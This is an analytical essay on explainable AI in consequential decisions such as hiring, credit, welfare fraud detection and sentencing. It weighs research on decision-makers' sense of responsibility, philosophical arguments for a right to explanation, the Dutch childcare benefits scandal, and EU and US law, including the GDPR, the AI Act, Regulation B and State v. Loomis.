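Public opinion can also influence the rules. Lima and colleagues argued in 2022 that assigning legal liability in a way most people find alien may provoke a backlash or slow the adoption of useful systems. Lawmakers therefore have reason to know what people think and to explain a rule that departs from it. The risk of backlash or slower adoption is a weaker reason to adopt the popular view, particularly if developers helped create that view by choosing what their explanations mention.

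### Whether the decision-maker feels responsible

How responsible Herbert feels can affect how carefully he decides. Matschak and colleagues draw on research showing that people who expect to answer for their judgments process information more thoroughly and are less prone to bias. If an explanation makes Herbert feel that the decision is the system's, he may check less, even though he is just as responsible for it.

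Their experiment with used-car prices gives only weak evidence that explanations have this effect. Finding the AI transparent correlated strongly with holding it responsible (0.63), but receiving explanations had a correlation of only 0.10 with holding it responsible, which could be due to chance. Perhaps people who were impressed by the AI gave it high ratings for everything.

The responsibility ratings are also ambiguous. Participants rated how far they agreed, for example, that the outcome was "the responsibility (contribution) of the AI". A participant could agree because the AI had obviously contributed, and still consider the decision entirely their own. The average rating was 3.3 out of 7, slightly below the middle of the scale.

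Stronger evidence shows that people feel less responsible when they have no choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. The screen always showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six available or greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

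People with a single option felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt that they had contributed less to the outcome and knew less. How responsible people felt did not differ significantly between two, four and six options. The groups did not differ significantly in how responsible they considered the AI's developer, so the single-option group did not simply shift responsibility to the developer.

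The single-option group could still refuse the action, but did so in only 22 of 700 decisions. They also made better decisions than the others in the first nine emergencies, because the AI always left the correct action available. They had therefore crashed less often by the time they filled in the questionnaire, which may partly explain why they felt less responsible.

People's sense of responsibility was not a reliable guide to whether they were responsible. In the tenth emergency, every action led to a crash, so nobody could have saved the drone. People with two or more options still felt more responsible than those with one, although this may partly reflect their earlier mistakes. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering pseudo-choices. If Herbert's software let him choose only between rejecting April now and rejecting her next week, he might feel responsible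 for the rejection even though he could not have accepted her.

The experiment varied how many options people had, but not whether the AI explained why it had removed the others. It therefore supports the view that taking away Herbert's choice would make him feel less responsible, but not that explaining the ranking would make him feel more responsible. An explanation might reduce the feeling of knowing too little without addressing the lack of choice. To test this, researchers would have to vary the number of options and the presence of an explanation independently.

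Matschak and colleagues recommend that software remind people of their role with a message such as "Final decision authority remains with you." If Herbert can overrule the ranking, the reminder might make him more careful. If the company disciplines managers who overrule it, the message would be false and would encourage both Herbert and April to blame him for a decision that wasn't his to make.

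## What is owed to the person affected

April asked why the company rejected her, and she may want an answer even if nobody deserves blame. Some people argue for explainable AI on the grounds that she is entitled to demand an explanation because the decision affects her, whether or not the explanation would have changed Herbert's mind.

### Who owes the answer

Coeckelbergh concludes from his relational view of responsibility that a human has to answer April, and that technical explanations of the ranking are only a means to this. The software therefore has to be transparent enough for Herbert to answer her, but it need not be fully transparent. Herbert must also be willing to answer and able to imagine what an applicant might ask, and developers should find out from the people affected what explanations they need. If decisions are made so fast, or in such numbers, that people can only ever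 ask "why?" when it is too late, Coeckelbergh thinks society should reconsider automating them.

On this view, a chart of feature weights that April cannot read may be good enough if Herbert can read it and use it to answer her, but a well-written letter from a language model is not good enough if nobody at the company would defend its contents. Coeckelbergh assumes that only humans can really give reasons. Some philosophers would dispute this, but his conclusion hardly depends on it, because even if the system had reasons for its ranking, Herbert made the decision and April is asking for his reasons.

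In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) try to show why Herbert has this duty. They follow the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that a moral duty binds both parties, so each must still accept it after imagining themselves in the other's place. A business owner who demands that a bank judge her application on merit must accept that the bank employee could demand the same of her. Software cannot exchange places with an applicant, so the duty stays with the person who uses the software. If that person doesn't know the grounds for a recommendation, she can say only that the AI made it. Brand and Nannini value explanations because they let her examine those grounds and either adopt them as her own or reject them.

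Exchanging places with the applicant does not settle the matter, however, because Herbert might say that he, as an applicant, would happily accept an unexplained ranking from a system that chose better managers than people do. Answering him requires explaining what applicants lose when they are given no explanation.

### The interest in self-advocacy

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that without explanations, people lose the ability to look after their own interests within institutions they cannot avoid. She calls this ability informed self-advocacy. It includes holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness, having some say in the rules, and planning, which requires knowing what the rules reward. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this, because nobody tells him the charge against him or the rules of the court.

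Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on the discretion of decision-makers. To establish a right, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that the burdens it imposes are tolerable.

Vredenburgh argues that evidence of unfair treatment is not an adequate substitute for an explanation. She discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the applications included personality tests, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. This happened without Behm ever receiving an explanation, but Vredenburgh points out that most people in his position do not have a lawyer for a father. An applicant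 who learns that her credit score counted against her probably won't know that the employer was using it to estimate trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful measure of it. She needs to know why the employer considered it relevant before she can object.

Vredenburgh limits the burden of explanation by requiring decision-makers to give people the general rules and the reasons for those rules, but not to reconstruct what moved them in each case. An Australian government algorithm for detecting welfare overpayments shows how useful it can be to know the general rule. The algorithm spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including when she was out of work and claiming benefits. After campaigners publicised the method, people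 could correct such mistakes without an explanation of their own debt notices.

Many people will still need help, so Vredenburgh adds a right to experts and advocates free of charge. When Indiana tried automated decisions on welfare eligibility, applicants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing.

April gets less from this account than one might expect. Vredenburgh thinks that explanations can be more abstract when an institution distributes benefits than when it imposes harms or withholds something people are entitled to. She also considers one employer's decision less serious than a decision about credit. For hiring, she describes a system in which employers have to justify themselves once there is evidence of discrimination, and she leaves open how much more fairness requires. But April knows only about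 her own rejection, which is little evidence of discrimination. Vredenburgh answers that a free advocate who hears from many rejected applicants could notice a pattern. That would require enough of them to come forward, and the company may be the only party with figures for everyone who applied.

### Three answers for April

What April can do with an explanation depends on its form. Suppose the system gives the average applicant 34 points and April 31, and the shortlist begins at 40. Each year of work abroad is worth 5 points. April has one year and the average applicant has three. The company could send her any of these answers:

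- A list of influential features: "Compared with the average applicant, you lost 10 points for experience abroad and 4 for your postcode, and gained 11 for your grades."
- A counterfactual: "With two more years of work abroad, you would have reached the shortlist."
- Herbert's own justification: "The new manager will run our Singapore office from the first day, and the last two resigned because they had never worked in the region. You have one year abroad and the woman we chose has four. Your grades were better, but I thought this mattered more."

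Assume that all three are true, which in Herbert's case means that he really did weigh her application in this way.

If April wants to know what to change, the counterfactual is the most direct explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to help people understand decisions, contest them and get a different result in future. The feature list shows where April lost points but not how many years abroad would be enough. However, the counterfactual holds only for this competition. If other rejected applicants follow the same advice, the next shortlist may start at 50 points. Herbert's justification gives no number, but it shows that experience in the region is what matters, so April would know not to spend the two years in Norway. Vredenburgh also prefers to tell people what tends to produce the result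 that the rules are meant to reward, such as success in the job, because they can then acquire that instead of a proxy for it.

Suppose April has worked abroad for three years, but somebody recorded only one year by mistake. Herbert's justification includes the wrong figure, so she can correct it at once. The feature list and the counterfactual should puzzle her, but she might conclude that the company sets a very high standard. Either would help her much more if it included the facts on file. If the mistake were in her grades, the counterfactual would give her no hint of it.

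April may instead accept the facts and dispute how much they matter. She could tell Herbert that she grew up in Singapore and speaks the languages his staff use. The feature list and the counterfactual do not help her make this argument, because they do not include the company's reason for caring about experience abroad.

The feature list is the most useful of the three for judging whether the company treated April fairly, because it mentions her postcode. April knows that she lives in a mostly Black neighbourhood and can ask what her address has to do with the job. The counterfactual is true, but it hides the effect of her postcode. Without the postcode penalty, she would have had 35 points and needed only one more year abroad. The company's letter to an applicant with the same CV and an address without the penalty would therefore have listed one more year instead of two. Neither applicant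 could notice the difference without seeing the other's letter.

Herbert's justification also hides the penalty, perhaps without his knowledge. He may have weighed the applications honestly, but after the ranking had made him less inclined to take April's seriously. The feature list shows only that the postcode counted. To learn how the system treats Black women in general, April would need results for many applicants. The company could give her a more useful answer by combining Herbert's reason with the recorded facts, the feature list and those results. That answer would also give her material for a complaint, so the company has little incentive to volunteer it.

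### The Dutch childcare benefits case

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities, which also administered childcare benefits, began using a model to find applications that were likely to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model using an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, parliamentary and ministerial documents, and letters from the government. The model checked each application against several dozen risk factors and added up points for those it met to produce a risk score. It also adjusted itself based on experience. The tax authorities automatically approved low-scoring applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who could label them as fraudulent.

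Like Herbert, this official had the system's output and the power to decide. According to Amnesty, the official received no information about why an application had scored high. One of the risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rejects this, reasonably, since applicants received higher scores for not being Dutch citizens.

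The Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Some who had only forgotten a signature or paid a contribution late had to repay large sums at once. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021. Amnesty blames the model only in part. It also blames harsh rules and a requirement that the tax authorities recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of looking for them.

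Many parents asked what was wrong with their applications and got no answer. EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, a summary from a network of digital rights groups, attributes this to officials not knowing why the system had flagged anyone. That can be only part of the explanation. Officials needed information about the score to explain why a parent had been selected for review, but an official who had reviewed the file should have been able to say which document was missing or which figure was incorrect without knowing anything about the model. Amnesty also reports that the tax authorities consistently refused to clarify their decisions, and not understanding the algorithm does not explain that refusal.

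Still, explaining the scores could have made a difference. If officials had seen "not a Dutch citizen" on a list of factors, some might have objected, and parents who saw it would have had grounds for a complaint. A counterfactual explanation could have left this factor out, for example by mentioning only a late payment. The obstacle to explaining the scores may not have been very technical. Even for a model whose weights changed over time, someone could have listed the points that made up a total if the authorities had kept a record of the weights. Amnesty calls the model a black box, and it was one to the officials at least partly because nobody showed them the factors and points.

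Amnesty recommends that authorities give people meaningful information about AI-supported decisions regardless of how much a human was involved. The Dutch case supports this recommendation, because an official was involved and parents still had no one who could tell them why they were under suspicion.

### Reasons that citizens could accept

The power of a tax authority raises a question of legitimacy that goes beyond the interests of individual parents. Many political philosophers hold that a state may exercise power over its citizens only for public reasons, which are reasons all citizens could accept even though they disagree about religion and the good life. Reuben Binns applied this idea to algorithms in 2018, arguing that anyone who uses an algorithm must justify it by values nobody can reasonably reject. According to Taylor, Seth Lazar makes the related argument that the people who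 authorise the use of power must be able to find out whether those who hold it are using it legitimately, and he thinks this requires explainable systems.

Jocelyn Maclure drew the strongest practical conclusion in 2021, when he proposed that the law require organisations to show that they can explain and justify algorithmic decisions affecting people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities. He answers the objection that human reasoning is also opaque by arguing that judges and doctors work within institutions that provide hearings, appeals and reviews, which bring out reasons an individual may have missed or hidden. He thinks opaque AI has no equivalent.

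Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Maclure's proposal fails on either reading. It may require people to know how an AI system reached its result, a standard medicine has never met even for its drugs. Or it may require only good reasons for allowing the system to be used, which regulators can give by testing its safety and accuracy, without anyone explaining its individual outputs. Da Silva would strengthen regulators instead of banning opaque systems. *No right to an explanation* also denies that public reason supports a right to explanation in most cases.

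Da Silva's argument is convincing for a diagnostic tool that regulators can test against known results, but less so for the Dutch model. To decide whether the state should be allowed to use that model, citizens needed to know that it counted lack of Dutch citizenship against people, which an accuracy test might not have revealed. So in a case like this, even the weaker reading requires the authorities to disclose something about how the model works, though not to explain every score.

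This applies less clearly to April, because her employer is not the state. Da Silva notes that people rarely regard even healthcare providers as political authorities. People need jobs as much as they need many public services, so one can extend the argument to private employers, but Vredenburgh's argument covers them more directly.

### Judging outcomes instead

Taylor's doubts about explanations rest on what a useful one would have to contain. Her first example is a refused mortgage, where the bank tells the applicant that the deciding factor was her lack of a long loan history. This may be enough if the applicant only wants to do better next time. But if she wants to know whether the bank is fair, she needs to know why it uses loan history. Loan history might indicate how responsibly people handle credit, or it might just be a sign of wealth, in which case the rule helps those who are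 already rich.

Taylor sees three obstacles to a right to such explanations. With complex systems, it may be impossible to find out reliably which factors made a difference. It may also make no sense to ask an automated system for reasons, any more than to ask a cloud why it rained. And even if both problems were solved, companies would have to reveal far more about their decisions than anyone ever demanded of bank managers. She therefore suggests evaluating automated systems by what they do to people. A system that consistently favours the rich is objectionable whatever the reason for its decisions.

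The second obstacle is less serious if the question goes to the right person. The applicant can ask the bank why it counts loan history, just as April can ask Herbert about experience abroad. Taylor accepts that a system's decisions may reflect the reasons of the company using it, but points out that companies often keep those reasons secret. This secrecy is a good argument for requiring companies to disclose their reasons, but it does not show that they cannot.

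Outcomes can reveal bias against a group, but April could not learn from them whether someone had entered the wrong number of years in her file, or what she could do differently next time. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well her approach would protect people's ability to pursue their own goals. Her approach might also fail for small groups. If only five Black women applied and the company shortlisted none, that could easily be chance.

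### Depending on experts and officials

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, objects that explanations can increase the power of the institution that gives them. She grants that people can use a correct counterfactual to get the outcome they want, but they do not learn why the suggested change matters and so have to take the advice on authority. Many different changes would usually work, and whoever designs the system decides which ones to mention. Pamuk imagines an algorithm that generates advice for parents on how to keep a child it has classified as at risk. The advice might be to give up alcohol, have psychiatric treatment or move house. The parents would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. A human social worker could have the same power over them, but they could at least argue with her.

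April would be under less pressure, since she can apply to other companies. But if many employers buy the same system, she may have to plan her career around its criteria.

Publishing technical details creates a different dependence, because most people need experts to interpret them. Pamuk's example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores the risk to children reported to a welfare agency in Pennsylvania. The agency was unusually open, releasing much of its data and inviting outside evaluations. Researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was racially biased. According to Pamuk, the officials never justified their aims in a forum that reached the families most affected.

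She therefore wants officials to justify the system as a whole by explaining what they want it to achieve, how they chose its target and training data, and who gains or loses from it. They should do so publicly, where citizens can reject the justification and impose political consequences. She criticises Binns for leaving too little room for such challenges. As she reads him, citizens receive a justification that meets a rational standard, whereas she wants them to argue about the standard.

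Her best example is the formula the British government used to predict school-leaving grades when the pandemic forced it to cancel exams. It relied partly on each school's past results. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools suffered the biggest reductions. Counterfactual explanations would have encouraged these students to work harder. The public benefited instead from learning that officials had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results close to past averages, and how this had led to the unequal treatment. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned. The formula did not use machine learning, but the case shows how bad outcomes can prompt a demand for reasons. Taylor's approach and Pamuk's therefore work well together.

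Pamuk and Vredenburgh differ most over experts. Vredenburgh wants to provide them, while Pamuk worries about the power they acquire. Much depends on whom the expert works for. Pamuk is thinking mainly of contractors with interests of their own, often from the companies that build the tools. Vredenburgh has in mind caseworkers and advocates, whose job is to help the person affected. April would still depend on her advocate, but the way people depend on their lawyers.

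Public justification could have exposed the citizenship factor and the pressure to recover money, but it would not have been enough for the Dutch parents, because each family would still have needed to know which document was missing. It fits April's case even less well, because a private company is not accountable to voters.

### What giving reasons does to the decision-maker

Explanations can also affect the person who has to give them. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, examine why legal systems so often require decision-makers to give reasons. They find four functions:

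1. It improves decisions, because someone who expects to explain herself thinks more carefully.
2. It enables people to challenge decisions that affect them.
3. It respects both parties as people who act for reasons and can understand them.
4. It strengthens the decision-maker's authority, because people accept decisions more readily when they come with reasons.

Their companion article, *Lost in Translation* (2023), sorts these by who benefits. The first serves the decision-maker, the second and third mainly the person affected, and the fourth the decision-making system as a whole.

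Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explainable AI serves only the fourth function, authority, well. A model's decisions do not improve because a separate method will later explain them, and a model has no reputation to lose. Most people cannot use a chart of feature weights to challenge a decision. It is doubtful that a machine can show respect. But machine-written explanations can be very effective at getting people to accept a decision, even a wrong one. The paper cites research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. Explanations that serve only authority are dangerous because they give people a reason to trust the system without making it more trustworthy.

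The argument depends on the assumption that a machine has replaced the human decision-maker. If Herbert makes the final decision, having to explain it to April could still make him more careful, but only if he has to come up with the explanation himself. If the software drafts a persuasive letter and he signs it, he doesn't have to find a reason he is willing to defend, and April may be less likely to complain. A feature list threatens his judgment less if he has to say which features he considers relevant and why, because he would then have to defend counting her postcode or stop counting it.

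Reasons are also of little use to April if her reply cannot change the decision. Vredenburgh points out that someone who learns why the state refused her benefits cannot get the decision overturned without an appeals process. If April shows that the company recorded one year abroad instead of three, someone there must have the power to reopen her application.

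## What the law requires to be explained

Whether April can legally demand an explanation depends on where she lives and, in the European Union, on how much Herbert relied on the software. EU law has general rules about automated decisions. US federal law has none, but US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and a Wisconsin case limits how judges may use risk scores.

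### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the organisation responsible for the data. If the organisation refuses, a data protection authority can order it to answer and fine it up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The person can also sue for compensation.

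The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by having someone like Herbert sign each decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a similar manoeuvre in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

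The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. April would face the same gap if the vendor kept the weights to itself and Herbert saw only the ranking.

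A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks used the score. The same software could therefore fall under Article 22 at one company and outside it at another. In hiring, the facts are harder to interpret. With 300 applicants for one post, Herbert will reject almost everyone whatever the software does, so a high rejection rate among low-ranked applicants is weak evidence that he relies on the ranking. It would be more informative to know how often he shortlists applicants the system ranked low.

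If the company runs the software itself, the ranking and the rejection come from the same organisation, and the issue is whether Herbert has a real part in the decision. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, his review must be more than a token gesture, and he must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The company therefore remains within Article 22 if Herbert approves every ranking without reading it or has no power to override it.

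### What the explanation has to contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved, and the agency went to court, relying on trade secrecy. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

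An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already told her enough. She sued again. The second court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding twelve months, so that she could check this information.

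The CJEU did not adopt this list, but held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complex the calculation, the agency must give an explanation that lets her understand which of her data it used. The Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her the extent to which different data would have changed the result. The agency would also have to explain why its actual assessment differed from the one it had described to her.

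The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A plausible account that does not match the calculation would not comply, even if CK found it clear. But the CJEU was also willing to accept something very close to a counterfactual explanation. Such an explanation can be true and still hide discrimination, just as April's left out the points she lost for her postcode. The ruling would also entitle April to understand which of her data the system used, so the company should not be able to omit the postcode altogether, though it might still leave out how much the postcode counted.

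Austrian law generally denied people access to information if this would reveal a business secret, but the Court also held that EU law rules out such a blanket exception. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. CK might therefore never see the weights, but an authority or court independent of the agency could. It took more than five years from the first Austrian judgment to establish what the agency had to explain to her.

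Both rulings interpret the original wording of Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new version that would make it easier to automate decisions needed for a contract.

April's position is weakest if Herbert reads her file, weighs it himself and treats the ranking as one factor among others. The decision is then not solely automated, and the rulings give her no right to learn how the system ranked her. She can still ask for the data the company holds about her, and might find that someone recorded one year abroad instead of three.

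Discrimination law gives her a little more. In 2012 the CJEU decided the case of Galina Meister, a software developer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. It held that she had no right to find out whether the company had hired somebody else, but that a court could treat the company's refusal to tell her anything as one of the facts that support a presumption of discrimination. April's company therefore takes some risk by staying silent, even where it has no duty to explain.

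### Decisions that a person takes with AI

The EU's AI Act covers the case that the GDPR leaves out. Article 86, in the consolidated text published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives a person the right to an explanation when an organisation takes a decision about her "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include recruitment and credit scoring.

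The company using the system has to give this explanation, so April would not have to pursue the vendor. It covers both the decision and the software. Herbert's employer would have to tell April that a system had ranked the applicants, what Herbert did with the ranking, and what the rejection was mainly based on. If it was based on experience abroad, the company would have to say so, but it is unclear whether it would also have to explain why this mattered for the job. It is also unclear whether a four-point penalty for her postcode would count as a "main element".

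The wording also leaves room for argument about how much a decision must depend on the output. The article requires only that the decision be based on it, but the Act's preamble refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. An employer could use that word to argue that a manager who also read the files owes no explanation. The article's own wording counts against this reading, which would bring back the gap in the GDPR.

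Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An AlgoSoc opinion piece argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect, partly because the GDPR already provides an equivalent right. That seems too pessimistic about decisions like Herbert's, where a person really decides and the GDPR right usually does not apply. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), insists that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, naming the system and listing a few vague factors would not be enough.

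April probably cannot use the right yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the Act. It does not mention Article 86, which by its wording has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and for the uses in the annex, the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027.

The Act will apply to systems that were on the market before that date only if their design changes significantly. The relevant sale is that of the first copy of the model. If the vendor first sells its hiring system in November 2027, a private company could buy an unchanged copy in 2029, and on this wording April would still have no claim under Article 86. For systems intended for public authorities, vendors and users must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

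The Act also requires a kind of explanation that April would never see. Under Article 14, vendors must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them, here Herbert and his colleagues, can interpret the output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse it. A vendor that fails risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover. In the experiments on decision support, however, people often followed bad advice even when they had an explanation and were free to reject it, so software could meet this standard without helping Herbert catch its errors.

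Under Article 26, employers must assign competent people to oversee the system, tell applicants that the system is in use, and keep its logs for at least six months. The logs could show a court how long Herbert had April's file open, but a company that deletes them after six months may have none left by the time she complains. Articles 14 and 26 also start to apply to hiring systems on 2 December 2027.

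The Act leaves member states to set the penalties for breaches of Article 86 itself. They may choose fines, warnings or other measures, so the penalty for refusing April an explanation could differ between countries.

### Credit refusals in the United States

Suppose April applies for a mortgage in the United States. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, the lender must tell her its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If it turns her down, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. It may not simply say that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards.

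Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that used a scoring system must give as its reasons factors that the system actually scored. It must include every principal factor, even if the applicant will not see what that factor has to do with repaying a loan. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can state "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. If April's postcode was one of the main reasons, the lender would have to tell her so, but it would not have to justify using it.

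The commentary accepts two ways for lenders to decide which factors were the principal ones. They can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant, or furthest below applicants who only just passed. The two comparisons can produce different lists for the same person, much as April's Shapley values changed with the baseline. Two lenders with identical models could therefore both comply while giving April different reasons.

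The duty still applies when a loan officer makes the decision. If she relied on her own judgment, the lender must state the factors in the file that she actually considered. If the lender used both a score and an officer's judgment, the reasons must come from whichever part of the process the applicant failed. A lender that breaks these rules may owe the applicant compensation and, in an individual lawsuit, up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

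The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender may not use a model too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. The CFPB also warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders would have to be able to check that the approximation was accurate, which might be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

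The Bureau withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025. According to the accounting firm Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025), it withdrew a later circular about its sample forms for refusal notices at the same time. In that later circular, the Bureau had warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the form if it was not the real one.

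The withdrawal did not repeal the statute or Regulation B, so lenders must still give applicants specific and true reasons. It did remove the regulator's stated view that a lender must be able to verify the output of a post hoc method. An applicant who doubts reasons produced by such a method may now have to persuade a court herself that the lender must be able to verify them, and she is unlikely to know which method the lender used.

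These notices cover credit. No general federal rule requires an American employer to tell April why it rejected her.

### Risk scores in sentencing

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report contained scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores, ruled out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

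Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the company kept its method secret, so he could not check whether the scores were accurate. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It pointed out that he could check the program's inputs, which were his criminal record and his answers to a questionnaire, but he had no right to learn how the program weighed them.

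The court limited how judges may use such scores. A judge may consider a score when deciding, for example, whether a low-risk offender could safely stay out of prison, but may not use it to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge must also state other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report that includes a score must warn the judge that the method is secret, that the scores rest on data about groups, that studies have raised concerns about how the program classifies minority offenders, and that nobody has validated the program for Wisconsin's population. A defendant whose judge ignores these limits can appeal.

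So a defendant in Wisconsin receives reasons from the judge and almost no information about the model. Those reasons can be good and still not show how the score affected the sentence. Loomis's judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Nobody can easily tell whether that is true, perhaps not even the judge. If it is false, his independent reasons hide the difference the score made.

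*State v. Loomis* differs most from CK's case on trade secrets. In the EU, an authority or court must see the secret information before deciding what to withhold, whereas the Wisconsin judges ruled without seeing how the program worked. One of them, Shirley Abrahamson, complained that neither side's lawyers could tell the court much about it. The decision binds only Wisconsin courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

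### Whose reasons the rules ask for

The rules differ on whether the affected person receives an explanation of the model or reasons from the decision-maker. They also differ on what happens when a person signs off on a decision they did not really make.

| Rule | What the affected person receives | If a person only signs | If a person really decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | How the system used her data | Duty applies | Duty usually does not apply |
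| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Duty applies | Duty applies if the decision is based on the output |
| US credit rules | The principal factors that counted against her | Duty applies | Duty applies |
| *State v. Loomis* | The judge's own reasons | Sentence is open to appeal | Judge's reasons are enough |

These rules roughly match the three answers the company could have sent April. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* allows something like the counterfactual, the American credit rules require a short list of influential features, and *State v. Loomis* requires the decision-maker's own justification. Article 86 could come closest to combining them, but no court has yet decided what "the main elements of the decision" covers.

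Under each of the first three rules, a company still has a duty to explain if its human decision-maker is only nominal, but April would need evidence of how Herbert works to prove that his role is nominal. The GDPR gives the company a reason to exaggerate his role, because its duty to explain the ranking depends on how much he contributed. A lender gains nothing from such exaggeration under the credit rules, because it must give reasons regardless of who or what made the decision.
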